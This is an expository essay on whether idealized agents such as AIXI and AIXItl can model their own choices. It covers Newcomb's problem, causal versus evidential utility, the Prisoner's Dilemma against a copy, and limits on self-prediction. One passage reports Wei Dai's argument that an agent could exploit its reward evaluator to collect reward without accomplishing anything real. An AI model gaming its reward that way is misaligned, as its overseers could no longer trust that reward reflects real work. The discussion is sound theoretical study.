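# Decision problems that test whether a bounded agent can model its own choices

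## What Solomonoff induction, AIXI and AIXItl compute

In most decision problems, an agent's choice affects its payoff only through what the choice causes. Decision theorists have also constructed problems in which the payoff depends on what the agent was going to choose. The best known is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* discusses it at length. An agent faces a transparent box that holds 1,000 dollars and an opaque box that holds either a million dollars or nothing. It may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has left the box empty if it expected the agent to take both. The agent's best evidence about what the opaque box contains is therefore its own upcoming choice.

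Such problems require an agent to work out what it will do and what it can infer from that choice about the rest of the world. This requires a self-model, the part of the agent's beliefs that represents its own decision process and lets it predict its choices.

Much of the argument about self-models concerns AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. No computer can run AIXI, so Hutter also defined a computable version, AIXItl. Critics first used self-prediction problems to argue that AIXItl fails for a reason other than too little computing power.

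### Agents, environments and histories

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) describes an agent and an environment that take turns. In turn $k$ the agent outputs an action $a_k$, and the environment returns a percept $e_k$, which consists of an observation $o_k$ and a numerical reward $r_k$. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far, $a_1e_1\ldots a_{k-1}e_{k-1}$. A policy is a rule that assigns a next action to every history. The environment is a rule that takes the history and the newest action and returns a percept, possibly at random. The agent's task is to maximize the sum of its rewards up to some last turn $m$.

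If the agent knew the environment's rule, it could calculate the best policy by searching every possible sequence of actions and observations to the end. AIXI is a proposal for an agent that does not know the rule and so needs a way to assign probabilities to all the possible rules.

### Solomonoff induction

It is easier to start with prediction alone, without actions. Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence by a weighted mixture of all computable hypotheses, in which shorter programs get more weight. Take a universal machine $U$, one that can run any program, and let coin flips write its program bit by bit. The probability that the output begins with the string $x$ is

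$$\xi(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits, and $x*$ stands for any string that begins with $x$. The weight $2^{-\ell(p)}$ is the chance that the coin flips produce $p$, so each extra bit halves it. The probability that $b$ is the next bit after $x$ is $\xi(xb)/\xi(x)$.

Suppose that only three programs existed (real ones would be much longer), and that the sequence turns out to begin 110.

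| Program | Length | Weight | Output | Share at the start | Share after 11 | Share after 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 1/8 | 111111… | 4/7 | 2/3 | 0 |
| B | 4 bits | 1/16 | 110110… | 2/7 | 1/3 | 1 |
| C | 5 bits | 1/32 | 101010… | 1/7 | 0 | 0 |

All three programs print 1 first, so the first bit eliminates none of them. For the second bit, the mixture gives 1 a probability of 6/7, the combined share of A and B. The bit is 1, which eliminates C. For the third bit, A predicts 1 and B predicts 0, so the mixture gives 1 a probability of 2/3. The bit is 0, which eliminates A even though it is the shortest program. The weights in the third column never change. The data only eliminate programs, and the shares of the remaining programs grow so that they still sum to 1. The full mixture works the same way, except that infinitely many programs always remain.

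If some program prints the sequence, the method's total prediction error is limited. The error at each step is the square of the amount by which the probability given to the actual next bit fell short of 1. Over the whole infinite sequence, these errors add up to at most $\tfrac12\ln 2$ times the length in bits of the shortest such program. For a 1,000-bit program the limit is about 347, so the mixture can give the true next bit a probability below one half at most 1,386 times. A similar bound holds when the sequence is drawn at random from a computable probability distribution.

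$\xi$ is uncomputable because no algorithm can tell in general which programs will eventually print $x$. A computer can only approximate $\xi(x)$ from below, adding each program's weight once that program has printed $x$. Functions that can be approximated from below are called *lower semicomputable*.

### AIXI's rule, term by term

AIXI is Hutter's uncomputable agent, which picks the action with the highest expected reward under a Solomonoff-style mixture of environments. A hypothesis is now a program $q$ that reads the agent's actions and prints percepts, turn by turn, and its weight is again $2^{-\ell(q)}$. In the notation of Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of what goes wrong when an agent is part of its own world, AIXI's action in turn $k$ is

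$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\ldots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\big[r_k+\ldots+r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum runs over every program $q$ that prints exactly the percepts $o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m$ when it reads the actions $a_1\ldots a_m$. Its total measures how plausible those percepts are, given those actions. The agent learns through this sum, because the percepts before turn $k$ have already happened and any program that would have printed different ones contributes nothing. The square bracket is the total reward the agent would collect from turn $k$ through turn $m$ if it received those percepts.

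The remaining operators are used to plan ahead. Each $\sum$ averages over the possible percepts in one turn, and each $\max$ picks the action with the best average for that turn. The $\sum$ and $\max$ operators alternate because the agent will see each percept before it chooses its next action. The outermost $\arg\max$ returns the action for the present turn.

Suppose two programs are still consistent with AIXI's history on its last turn. Program $q_1$ is 3 bits long and gives a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right. Program $q_2$ is 4 bits long and gives 0 for left and 3 for right. Left scores $\tfrac18\times1=\tfrac18$ and right scores $\tfrac1{16}\times3=\tfrac3{16}$, so AIXI goes right, even though the mixture makes left twice as likely to be the better move. The weights do not add up to 1, but rescaling them all by the same factor would not change which action scores higher.

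Each of AIXI's own actions appears in the formula either as an input that $q$ reads or as the variable under a $\max$. No factor gives the probability that AIXI will choose $a_k$. Hutter's notation separates the quantities that have a probability from the quantities that serve as conditions, and he states that the actions are "always conditions".

With two possible actions and a single turn, the percept probabilities in AIXI's mixture add up to 1 for each action, so the table of all action-percept pairs adds up to 2. (Each sum can fall a little short of 1, because some programs stop printing.) A distribution that also predicted the action would have to divide a total of 1 between the two actions. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) state formally that AIXI's mixture, as a function of whole histories, is not a probability distribution,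 even under a definition that lets the total fall below 1.

AIXI's actions therefore also never count as evidence for it. Every surviving program takes each action as input, and only the percept that follows can eliminate a program. Even if AIXI went left a thousand times in a row, its mixture would still not define a probability of going left on the next turn.

The nested $\max$ operators do, however, encode the assumption that AIXI will again take the action with the highest expected reward on each later turn. This assumption is part of the formula, so AIXI did not learn it from data, and no percept could make AIXI revise it.

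### Cartesian and embedded agents

AIXI is a Cartesian agent. In its model, it is outside the world and connected to it only by an input and an output channel. Wyeth and Hutter compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses the buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating him. In Hutter's original set-up, the agent and environment are two machines, each with a private work tape that the other cannot read. Newcomb's predictor fits badly with this separation, because it can predict reliably only if it has some information about how the agent decides.

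An embedded agent is one whose computation is part of the world it predicts. Demski and Garrabrant describe an embedded agent named Emmy, whose choice is part of the environment she is reasoning about. She is smaller than that environment, so she cannot hold a complete model of it. The environment may also contain copies of her, in which case it is no longer obvious where her output channel is.

Embeddedness also threatens the convergence guarantees that make AIXI attractive. A learner's hypothesis class is the set of possible worlds to which it gives positive probability; for AIXI, these are all the environments whose percept probabilities are lower semicomputable. A learner has a grain of truth if the process that generates its data has positive prior probability. If that prior probability is $w$, the learner's mixture of hypotheses gives every stretch of data at least $w$ times the probability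 that the true process gives it. The convergence results depend on this bound and need $w$ to be positive. AIXI is not lower semicomputable, so, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out, a world that contains a second AIXI lies outside the first one's hypothesis class.

### Causal and evidential expected utility

For an embedded agent an action has two roles, and Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, have a homely example: looking at cat pictures online can be a means of procrastinating and, at the same time, evidence that the air in the room is bad. They model this with a hidden state $s$ of the world that influences both the agent's action $a$ and the percept $e$ that follows. In Newcomb's problem the hidden state includes what is in the opaque box. With $u(e)$ for the utility of a percept, an act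 then has two different values:

$$\text{evidential: }\sum_e u(e)\sum_s P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s\mid a)\qquad\text{causal: }\sum_e u(e)\sum_s P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s)$$

The two expected utilities differ only in the last factor, the probability of the hidden state. Evidential expected utility judges an act by what it is evidence for, so it uses the probability of the hidden state *given the act*. In causal expected utility, which judges an act by what it brings about, choosing the act does not change the probability of that state, because the act does not cause it.

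Suppose that Newcomb's predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever way the agent chooses. The evidential value of taking one box is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 dollars, and the value of taking both is 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 dollars. The causal calculation uses a single probability that the opaque box is full, which the agent has to derive from a prediction of its own choice. If it thinks it is equally likely to choose either way, that probability is one half, and the causal values are 500,000 dollars for one box and 501,000 for both. A different self-prediction would change both values by the same amount, so taking both boxes would always be worth 1,000 dollars more.

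Philosophers have not settled which value should guide choice. Critics of the causal rule observe that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem end up richer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of the rule answer that the problem simply rewards irrationality. The evidential rule also faces objections. Everitt and colleagues describe a parasite that makes its hosts unwell and fond of cats. An agent offered a kitten would enjoy petting it and could not catch the parasite that way. But people who pet kittens are more likely to have the parasite, so the evidential rule recommends leaving the kitten alone, even though this seems to avoid bad news without preventing illness.

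Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI's mixture "explicitly causal". This fits the formula, in which the unknown program $q$ serves as the hidden state and AIXI's choice of action does not change $q$'s weight.

### AIXItl

The obvious way to make AIXI computable is to keep its formula and restrict the mixture to environment programs of limited length and running time. Hutter finds this disappointing because the agent would still have to search every sequence of actions and percepts up to its horizon, and the guarantee would compare it only with other agents that search by brute force. He remarks that a brute-force chess player with a reasonable time limit plays very badly.

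AIXItl therefore searches over candidate *policies* rather than models of the environment. It considers only programs of length at most $l$ that run for at most $t$ steps per turn. Each program is a complete decision-maker and can use any method to choose its actions. In each turn, a candidate $p$ prints an action and a number $w$, its rating. The rating is supposed to estimate $V$, the expected reward that $p$ would collect from then on if it stayed in control, under AIXI's own mixture of environments.

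Hutter admits a candidate only if there is a formal proof that its rating never exceeds $V$, in any turn, after any history. Without this requirement, a two-line program that always printed an enormous number would win every turn. AIXItl cannot check ratings by calculating $V$ instead, because $V$ is uncomputable. The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Write out every binary string of a fixed length $l_P$ and check whether it encodes a proof that some program $p$ never overrates itself. Keep every $p$ for which it does.
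2. Discard the programs longer than $l$ bits.
3. Put a clock on the rest. If a program has not answered within $t$ steps of a turn, stop it and give it a rating of 0 and an arbitrary action. (Hutter assumes that rewards are never negative, so 0 cannot be an overestimate.)
4. In each turn, run all the remaining programs on the actual history, find the one with the highest rating, and output its action.
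5. Read the new percept and go back to step 4.

The proof search runs once and takes time of order $l_P^2\cdot2^{l_P}$. Each turn then takes time of order $t\cdot2^l$, since there are roughly $2^l$ programs to run and each may take $t$ steps. A limit of only 100 bits allows about $10^{30}$ programs per turn. Hutter calls the factor $2^l$ unreasonably large, and the set-up time is even longer, because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program. AIXItl therefore uses far more computation on each turn than any program it runs, which will matter when the environment contains another AIXItl.

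The winning candidate can change from one turn to the next, so every candidate must be able to rate itself on histories that other candidates' actions produced. Each candidate always rates itself as if it will keep control until the end, which is false whenever a rival wins the next turn. A candidate may contain any internal model that fits within its $l$ bits and $t$ steps, but the step that selects among candidates compares only their ratings. Like AIXI's formula, this selection step has no term for what AIXItl as a whole will do.

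Hutter proved that AIXItl is "effectively more or equally intelligent" than any program that meets the limits $l$ and $t$ and has a proof of length at most $l_P$ that it never overrates itself. In this ordering, one program stands at least as high as another if its rating is at least as high in every turn, after every history. The theorem follows almost immediately, because AIXItl always adopts the highest rating available. These ratings are proven lower bounds on expected reward under AIXI's mixture. The theorem does not guarantee that AIXItl will collect more reward than its rivals in each particular environment, and it does not compare AIXItl with agents that have AIXItl's own computing budget. Hutter notes that the best imaginable result would be an agent that needs only time $t$ and matches every rival that runs in time $t$, but that such an agent may not exist.

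He also names cases that the theorem does not cover. A program may choose well but be unable to justify its choices with a high rating in the time allowed. It may never overrate itself but have no proof of this, or only a proof longer than $l_P$. Switching between candidates can also hurt performance mid-task, much as a chess player may struggle to continue a game that somebody else began. Informally, Hutter goes further than the theorem and says that, roughly speaking, if any computable solution to some or all of the problems of AI exists, AIXItl is such a solution.

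## Choosing a fair problem: the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

In 2003 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told a mailing list on artificial general intelligence that he had found a physical task that humans could do easily and AIXItl could not. Ben Goertzel, who was building an AI system called Novamente, replied that he did not believe it. List members had reason to think well of AIXItl. An undated message in *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, on Hutter's website, loosely describes AIXItl's guarantee as a proof that it matches the intelligence of every program up to a given length, apart from constant factors that may be very large. Hutter's theorem is weaker, since it ranks programs only by the expected reward they can prove for themselves.

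Yudkowsky and Goertzel were arguing about AI safety and used AIXI as a test case. Someone who defends an unfinished design can answer any objection by promising a future feature. AIXI is completely specified, so its defenders can't do this. If a researcher intuitively approved of AIXI and it then failed at something concrete, the researcher would have to distrust those intuitions.

### The conditions

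Yudkowsky said in advance what would count as a good example. The problem had to be intuitively fair, physically realisable and have important real-world analogues. An agent had to be able to solve it using rational reasoning that AIXItl lacks, and reward had to be the only measure of success.

The condition about reward excludes a class of complaints about AIXI's goals. The computer engineer Wei Dai had raised one with Hutter a year earlier, on another list. In Hutter's set-up, the environment evaluates the agent's decisions and gives the reward. *Re: decision theory papers* (Dai, 2002) argued that an agent cleverer than the evaluator could exploit it and collect reward without accomplishing anything real, much as drug users do. Under Yudkowsky's condition, that agent would count as a success. To win the challenge, a critic has to show that AIXItl would get less reward than some other reasoner.

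The target was AIXItl because the test had to be physically realisable. Nobody could build a test that contains a second AIXI, but a sufficiently large universe could hold two AIXItls. This requirement also favours tests whose predictor is easy to explain, such as a second machine running the same program.

Real agents often know something about each other before they meet. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) observes that applications of game theory often neglect such outside information. For example, two self-driving cars with the same software may meet on a road too narrow for both. Each car's own code is then a good description of how the other will decide. Yudkowsky called the problem important for a more speculative reason. He suspected that minds more advanced than ours would cooperate because of such similarities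 much more often than people do.

AIXItl can also fail a game for reasons unrelated to modeling itself. In *How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning*, a forum post, the agent sees a random-looking 512-bit string $h$ and presses a button marked 0 or 1. It then sees a 256-bit string $s$ whose SHA-512 hash is $h$ (a hash function is easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse). Pressing 1 also earns a dollar. A person ignores the strings and presses 1. A bounded learner that tries to predict every bit of its percepts would have to recover $s$ from $h$, and it runs out of time. Enough computing power would solve this problem, so failing the game doesn't show that an agent lacks a self-model.

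Yudkowsky left "intuitively fair" undefined. On a minimal reading, a problem is fair if every player faces the same rules and the payoff depends on what the players do, so nobody loses just for having the wrong source code.

### Why Gödel statements do not qualify

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, tried to guess what Yudkowsky had in mind. He suggested showing the agent a series of mathematical statements, some like Gödel's, asking whether each was true, and rewarding correct answers. Legg suspected that this was too close to the physicist Roger Penrose's argument that human mathematicians can see truths that no machine can prove.

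Kurt Gödel showed how to write, in a formal system such as that of the *Principia Mathematica*, a statement that amounts to "this system cannot prove this statement". If the system is consistent, the statement is true and the system cannot prove it. Yudkowsky objects that the system can itself prove that its consistency implies the Gödel statement, so humans have no advantage there. Humans believe that the system is consistent because nobody has yet found a contradiction in it, and AIXItl can use that kind of inductive evidence too.

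He also predicted that AIXItl would probably infer rules something like those of the *Principia* from the first few theorems. Once it lost reward on a Gödel statement, it would move to a richer set of rules that marks the statement as true. In the long run it would learn the examiner's marking procedure, and learn it perfectly if that procedure fits within AIXItl's limits. Humans might well do worse, because a contestant who had learned that statements of this type always turn out true could, out of habit, endorse the claim that he will never endorse that very claim, and thereby make it false.

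Yudkowsky did not prove that AIXItl would learn all this, and it does not follow from Hutter's theorem. But his objection to Legg's test does not depend on such a proof. Except for an occasional statement about the contestant himself, the correct answers are fixed facts that do not depend on who is answering. A machine that learns from reward can learn such facts by trial and error, as a person can. To test for a self-model, a problem must have a correct answer that depends on the agent's own choice.

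### One round against a copy

Yudkowsky's example was a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a later exchange on the forum LessWrong, a participant who had read the 2003 discussion summarised the argument that AIXI would defect even against its mirror image because it would not recognise the symmetry.

In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. With the usual numbers, the first player's rewards are as follows.

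| First player's move | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

The second player is another machine running the same deterministic program on the same inputs. The two machines therefore always make the same move, and each gets either 3 or 1.

The copies still have opposed interests, because each cares only about its own reward. *Where do selfish values come from?*, another forum post, gives AIXI as an example of a selfish agent, since its utility depends on its own perceptions, which do not include the reward paid in the other room. If each copy instead maximised the total reward, there would be no dilemma, because cooperating would raise the total from 5 to 6 if the other cooperated and from 2 to 5 if it defected. Yudkowsky's later essay *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* complains that the usual story asks human players to pretend to be entirely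 selfish, which they cannot really do, whereas AIXItl actually is entirely selfish.

Suppose that the agent treats the copy's move as independent of its own, and let $q$ be the probability that the copy cooperates. Then

$$\text{cooperate: }3q\qquad\text{defect: }5q+1(1-q)=1+4q$$

Defecting is better by $1+q$, which is positive for every value of $q$, so an agent that reasons this way does not need to estimate what its copy will do.

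Now suppose that the copy makes the same move as the agent with probability $r$, whichever move the agent makes. Then

$$\text{cooperate: }3r\qquad\text{defect: }1\cdot r+5(1-r)=5-4r$$

Cooperating wins when $7r>5$, that is, when $r$ exceeds 5/7, or about 0.71. At $r=0.9$ the values are 2.7 and 1.4. For exact copies $r=1$, and the values are simply 3 and 1. (The probability of a match may also differ between the two moves. If it is $r_C$ after cooperating and $r_D$ after defecting, cooperation wins when $3r_C+4r_D>5$.)

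Holding the copy's move fixed gives the causal expected utility of each act, and conditioning on the agent's own act gives the evidential expected utility. AIXI's mixture is causal in form, which suggests that both AIXI and AIXItl will defect, but this is not guaranteed. Some programs in the mixture read the agent's action and print a percept in which the other player did the same. The weight of these programs before the first move depends on the choice of universal machine, and with a suitable choice the agent would cooperate. That cooperation would result from an accident of its prior, and not from the argument that settles the matter for a human reader, which is that the other machine is running the same program on the same inputs.

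### What AIXItl cannot infer from its twin

*The Problem with AIXI* is a dialogue between "Rob B", who argues Yudkowsky's side, and Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI. Rob claims that if two identical AIXItls met, neither could draw any direct inference from its twin's computations to its own. One of his reasons is that no program AIXItl considers has enough computing time to contain a working model of AIXItl.

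In reply to the general charge that AIXItl lacks self-models, Xia suggests attaching a scanner that reads AIXItl's own transistors into its input. The simplest hypothesis about its percepts will then come to include a description of its own hardware. Hutter apparently holds a similar view. In a comment under *The Problem with AIXI*, a reader who had discussed the matter with him reported that, as he understood Hutter, an agent would build a self-model by watching itself act, as people do when they see their own hand holding a pen. The reader made an exception for the hardware that produces and stores the action bits, which is the part that matters in the copy game.

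The argument from size is weaker than it looks. Another LessWrong commenter pointed out that other humans don't fit into a human's hypothesis space either, yet people generalise from one another. We can know that a program gives the same output whenever it gets the same input without simulating it. A program within AIXItl's limits could encode that argument in a few lines.

Rob's other reason, that AIXItl's assumptions about its own future actions are fixed by definition, does not depend on size. Even if a candidate program inside AIXItl correctly identifies the other machine as an AIXItl with the same inputs, it must still rate itself by the reward it would get if its actions were fed into an environment that already contains that machine. In that calculation, the other machine's move is the same whichever action the candidate takes, so defecting earns a higher reward. Xia's scanner would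 make the description of the hardware more accurate but would not change the calculation.

### Learning from repeated play

If the two machines play many rounds and each sees the results, AIXItl has another way to reach cooperation. AIXI's mixture contains a very short program in which the agent's move causes the other player to make the same move. Neither machine's move actually causes the other's, but the program predicts every round correctly. A candidate inside AIXItl could rely on this hypothesis without any self-model.

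The copies may never generate the evidence needed to tell that they mirror each other. Suppose both have defected since the first round. The mirror hypothesis predicts this record, and so does the hypothesis that the other player always defects. The two hypotheses differ only in what they predict the other player would do if the agent cooperated, so percepts from rounds of defection cannot distinguish them.

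Whether cooperation is worth a try depends on the time left. Let $n$ be the number of rounds remaining, let $\mu$ be the probability of the mirror hypothesis, and suppose that "always defects" is the only alternative. Trying cooperation gains 2 points in each remaining round if the mirror hypothesis is true, and otherwise costs 1 point once. The experiment pays when

$$2n\mu>1-\mu,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad\mu>\frac{1}{2n+1}$$

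With 100 rounds left, a probability of about half a percent is enough to justify the experiment, but in the last round the probability must be one third. The copies have identical histories, so they will try the experiment in the same round. Each will then receive 3, which immediately rules out the hypothesis "always defects".

So a moderately open-minded AIXItl could learn to cooperate, but nothing guarantees that it will be open-minded. Hutter conjectured that AIXI's average performance would approach the optimum in every computable environment, but Laurent Orseau refuted this by proving that AIXI eventually stops exploring. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) goes further and shows that for any computable policy there is a "dogmatic" prior under which AIXI follows that policy as long as its expected future reward stays above a set positive threshold. The prior gives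 most of its weight to worlds in which any departure from the policy permanently ends all reward. "Always defect" is a computable policy, and against a copy it earns a steady 1 per round. An AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior would therefore keep defecting and never discover that cooperating would not end its reward.

Other universal agents have better guarantees. One is AIQI, which learns to predict the return from each action instead of modelling the environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proves that AIQI eventually comes within a small margin of optimal behaviour. The proof assumes a grain of truth, an assumption that may not hold in a game against a copy because the process that generates the data then includes another agent of the same kind.

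Random exploration, a common remedy for agents that settle on a choice too early, can backfire against a copy. Suppose that both copies normally defect, but each independently tries cooperating in 1% of rounds. When one copy cooperates, the other defects 99% of the time, so cooperating earns an average of 0.03 and defecting earns 1.04. Each copy would conclude that cooperating is much worse than defecting, because they explore at different times and their moves no longer match. Copies that use the same random numbers would avoid this problem.

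A run of mutual cooperation is equally consistent with the mirror hypothesis and the more accurate hypothesis that the other machine is computing its moves separately. Under the second hypothesis, defecting in the last round would earn 5, so the agent will cooperate in that round only if it gives the mirror hypothesis a probability above one half. The data can never distinguish the two hypotheses, because exact copies never make different moves. If an AIXItl came to believe the more accurate one, it and its copy would both defect and get 1 each. Success in the repeated game is therefore poor evidence of a self-model, and the single round is the better test.

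### Superrationality and the Golden Law

To cooperate in a single round, an agent needs a principle that lets it reason from its own choice to its copy's. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed one, which he called superrationality. He argued that if a symmetrical problem has one rational answer, all fully rational players will reach it, so each should choose the answer that is best when everyone chooses it.

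Yudkowsky offered a more general version, which he called the Golden Law. A decision process is a mathematical pattern, and several physical systems may carry out the same pattern, in which case their outputs will be correlated. Under this law, an agent evaluates an action by assuming that every system running the pattern produces it. In the copy game, each machine gets 3 if the pattern's output is "cooperate" and 1 if it is "defect". A purely selfish agent can follow this reasoning, because the other machine's move matters to it only through its own reward.

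On the mailing list, Dai doubted that game theorists accept superrationality as valid, and asked why advanced minds should be expected to use it. Yudkowsky answered that Dai had already stated the principle himself, when he defined expected utility as an average over possible states of the multiverse, weighting each by the probability that it is the actual state "if the course was chosen". But that definition doesn't settle the disagreement, which is over how to read the "if". A causal decision theorist can accept the definition and take the "if" to be about what the choice would cause, and on that reading the choice doesn't affect the copy's move.

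The Golden Law also differs from the evidential rule. In the parasite example of Everitt and colleagues, the evidential rule recommends leaving the kitten alone, but the Golden Law gives no reason to do so, because the parasite does not carry out the agent's decision process. Both rules recommend cooperation against an exact copy of the agent, where the match between their choices follows from the mathematics of the program.

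Dai was right that standard game theory recommends defection in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Its defenders can argue that, since the copy cooperated, the cooperator would have received 5 by defecting. But who has the better account of rationality matters little for the challenge, because success depends only on reward, and AIXItl is by definition an attempt to maximise reward. Two agents playing each other get 3 each if they follow the Golden Law and 1 each if they defect.

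The law is harder to defend when the players are merely similar. Yudkowsky wrote that the correlation would be imperfect but still nonzero, and with these payoffs a nonzero correlation is not enough to justify cooperating. At $r=0.6$, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 2.6. His statement of the law also gives no method for calculating $r$. A scenario from LessWrong shows the difficulty. Two people each design an AI, the two AIs play a single Prisoner's Dilemma with their source code hidden, and each designer receives his own AI's score. The designers may be equally skilled and may have read the same papers. Yet if it is rational for them to defect against each other, it is hard to see why they should not build AIs that defect too.

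### Whether the game is cherry-picked

One participant in the LessWrong exchange objected to grading minds on a cherry-picked selection of games. He said that for every game in which some feature looks desirable, there are others in which it does not help or even does harm, and gave the ability to recognise a copy of oneself as one example. Another participant replied that the Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard introduction to problems of cooperation. The game is certainly well known, but that does not rule out cherry-picking.

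The objection holds in a simple game where both players get 3 if their moves differ and nothing if they match. Exact deterministic copies always score zero, even if they recognise each other. Two players who toss separate coins average 1.5 each.

The mathematics also partly supports him. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* proves that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. Rankings by average performance depend on the choice of universal prior. AIXI itself scores close to the minimum under an unfavourable prior, and any computable policy can score close to the maximum under a prior that favours it. A list of games therefore can't show that one agent is better overall until someone decides how much each game should count.

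Yudkowsky made the narrower claim that there is at least one fair problem on which AIXItl does worse than a reasoner with no more computing power. A single example would prove this and refute the loose version of AIXItl's guarantee that circulated on the list. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on whether the example is fair, since anyone can produce an unfair one, such as a machine that scans each player's code and pays everyone except AIXItl. The copy game is fairer because its payoffs depend only on the moves, but its fairness can still be disputed. Each program faces an opponent that makes the same move it does, so a program that cooperates never faces the same opponent as one that defects. Anyone who accepts the game as fair has to hold that "play against a copy of yourself" is one rule that applies equally to everybody.

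The claim that humans find the problem easy has less support, because nobody has an exact copy to play against. A game theorist convinced that defection is rational would presumably defect, as would his copy, and each would get a payoff of 1.

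## Setting aside problems that no predictor can solve

Defecting in the copy game counts as a failure only because other programs do better. Two copies of a program that always cooperates, for example, get 3 each. If every possible agent had to score 1, we would learn nothing about AIXItl from its score of 1. Someone testing self-prediction can easily build a problem like that by accident, because predicting a choice can change it.

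### The diagonal problem

In a diagonal problem, whatever anyone predicts, the opposite happens. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. When the box is given a prediction of which light it will show next, it shows the other one. An agent that reads a prediction of its own choice and does the opposite is the same kind of device.

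The proof that no prediction fed to the box can be right takes a few lines. Let $p$ be the prediction and $f(p)$ the light that the box shows after receiving it. The prediction is right only if

$$f(p)=p$$

But $f(\text{red})=\text{green}$ and $f(\text{green})=\text{red}$, so neither of the two possible predictions is right.

The proof holds however the predictor arrived at $p$, whether by guessing or by calculating for a thousand years from a perfect description of the box. The predictor has to hand over one of two words, and either one will be wrong. Many people's first idea is to have the predictor reverse its prediction before handing it over. Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, answer that no number of reversals helps, because the chooser defies whichever prediction comes out last.

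The predictor fails even when it knows what the box will show. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, add a rule that a predictor who finds no correct answer must submit a default, say "red". Everyone, including the predictor, then knows that the box will show green. The predictor still can't submit "green", because the box would then show red. An agent would fail a test built this way whether it had a flawless self-model or none at all.

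Ismael also gives a version with no delay between prediction and event, in which a machine must say whether the answer it is about to display is "no". If it displays "no", the true answer was yes, and if it displays "yes", the true answer was no. According to the blog post *Laplace's Demon* (2014), the physicist David Wolpert used a very similar question in 2008, in a variation on Georg Cantor's diagonal argument, to argue that no machine can predict everything. The proof applies only to definite predictions, and the devices in *Reflective Oracles* (2015) avoid the contradiction by randomising their answers.

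### Why a program cannot finish simulating itself

An agent that has its own source code might try to discover its choice by running that code. Consider a program with two instructions:

1. Simulate this whole program, step by step, until it prints something.
2. Print the same thing.

Suppose the program stops after $T$ steps. The simulation alone takes at least $T$ steps, because the program spends at least one step on each step it simulates, and printing takes at least one more. So $T\geq T+1$, which is false for every finite number. The program therefore never prints anything. A faster computer wouldn't help, because the simulation has no last step. The program fails even though it is written to do whatever the simulation does, rather than to defy a prediction.

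The same problem can arise when two programs simulate each other. If program A has to finish simulating B before it answers, and B has to finish simulating A, neither answers. This would happen to copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma if each tried to find out the other's move by running the other's code to the end.

A different argument limits prediction by any method, including methods that avoid simulation. By Kleene's recursion theorem, for any prediction program $G$ there is a program $D$ that runs $G$ on $D$'s own code and prints the opposite of $G$'s answer. $G$ therefore gives either a wrong answer about $D$ or no answer. *Uncomputability and free will* (2012) presents such a program as an agent that falsifies predictions about herself, and *Fixed Points, a Predictor-Impossibility Theorem, and Applications* (2026) derives an impossibility theorem for predictors from Kleene's theorem.

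These theorems are weaker than the proof about the box. $G$ mispredicts $D$, but other predictors need not. If $G$ outputs "red", then $D$ prints "green", and a trivial program that outputs "green" for everything is right about $D$. So no single program predicts all programs, but it does not follow that some program is unpredictable to all of them. *Uncomputability and free will* goes further, concluding that the part of an agent responsible for such predictions must in some sense be extra-physical, but that would follow only if some part of the agent could make them all.

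### What an agent can still predict

The step-counting argument rules out complete, step-by-step self-simulation, but it doesn't rule out shortcuts. If a program counts to a billion and then always prints "left", anyone can learn its output by reading the last line, without doing the counting. An agent can reason about its own code in the same way, and can sometimes prove what it will do. In the copy game, it only needs to know that the two moves will match.

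Partial predictions are possible too. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, points out that we can always predict that a defiant chooser will pick one of the available options. If there are 100 options and somebody has told the chooser that they will pick number 37, a bystander can also predict that they won't pick it. This prediction is safe but nearly uninformative, and it becomes less informative as the number of options grows.

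The predictor can also hide its prediction from the agent. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) suggests that Alice, who wants to predict Bob, could put her prediction in a sealed envelope that Bob opens after he chooses. She could also send him a cryptographic commitment, a scrambled message that he can't read until she releases the key and that she can't alter after sending it. Predicting Bob might take Alice as much computation as Bob uses to choose, but she can still do it if she has more computing power than he does. A predictor would need an enormous but finite amount of computation to simulate AIXItl.

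### Popper, MacKay and Scriven

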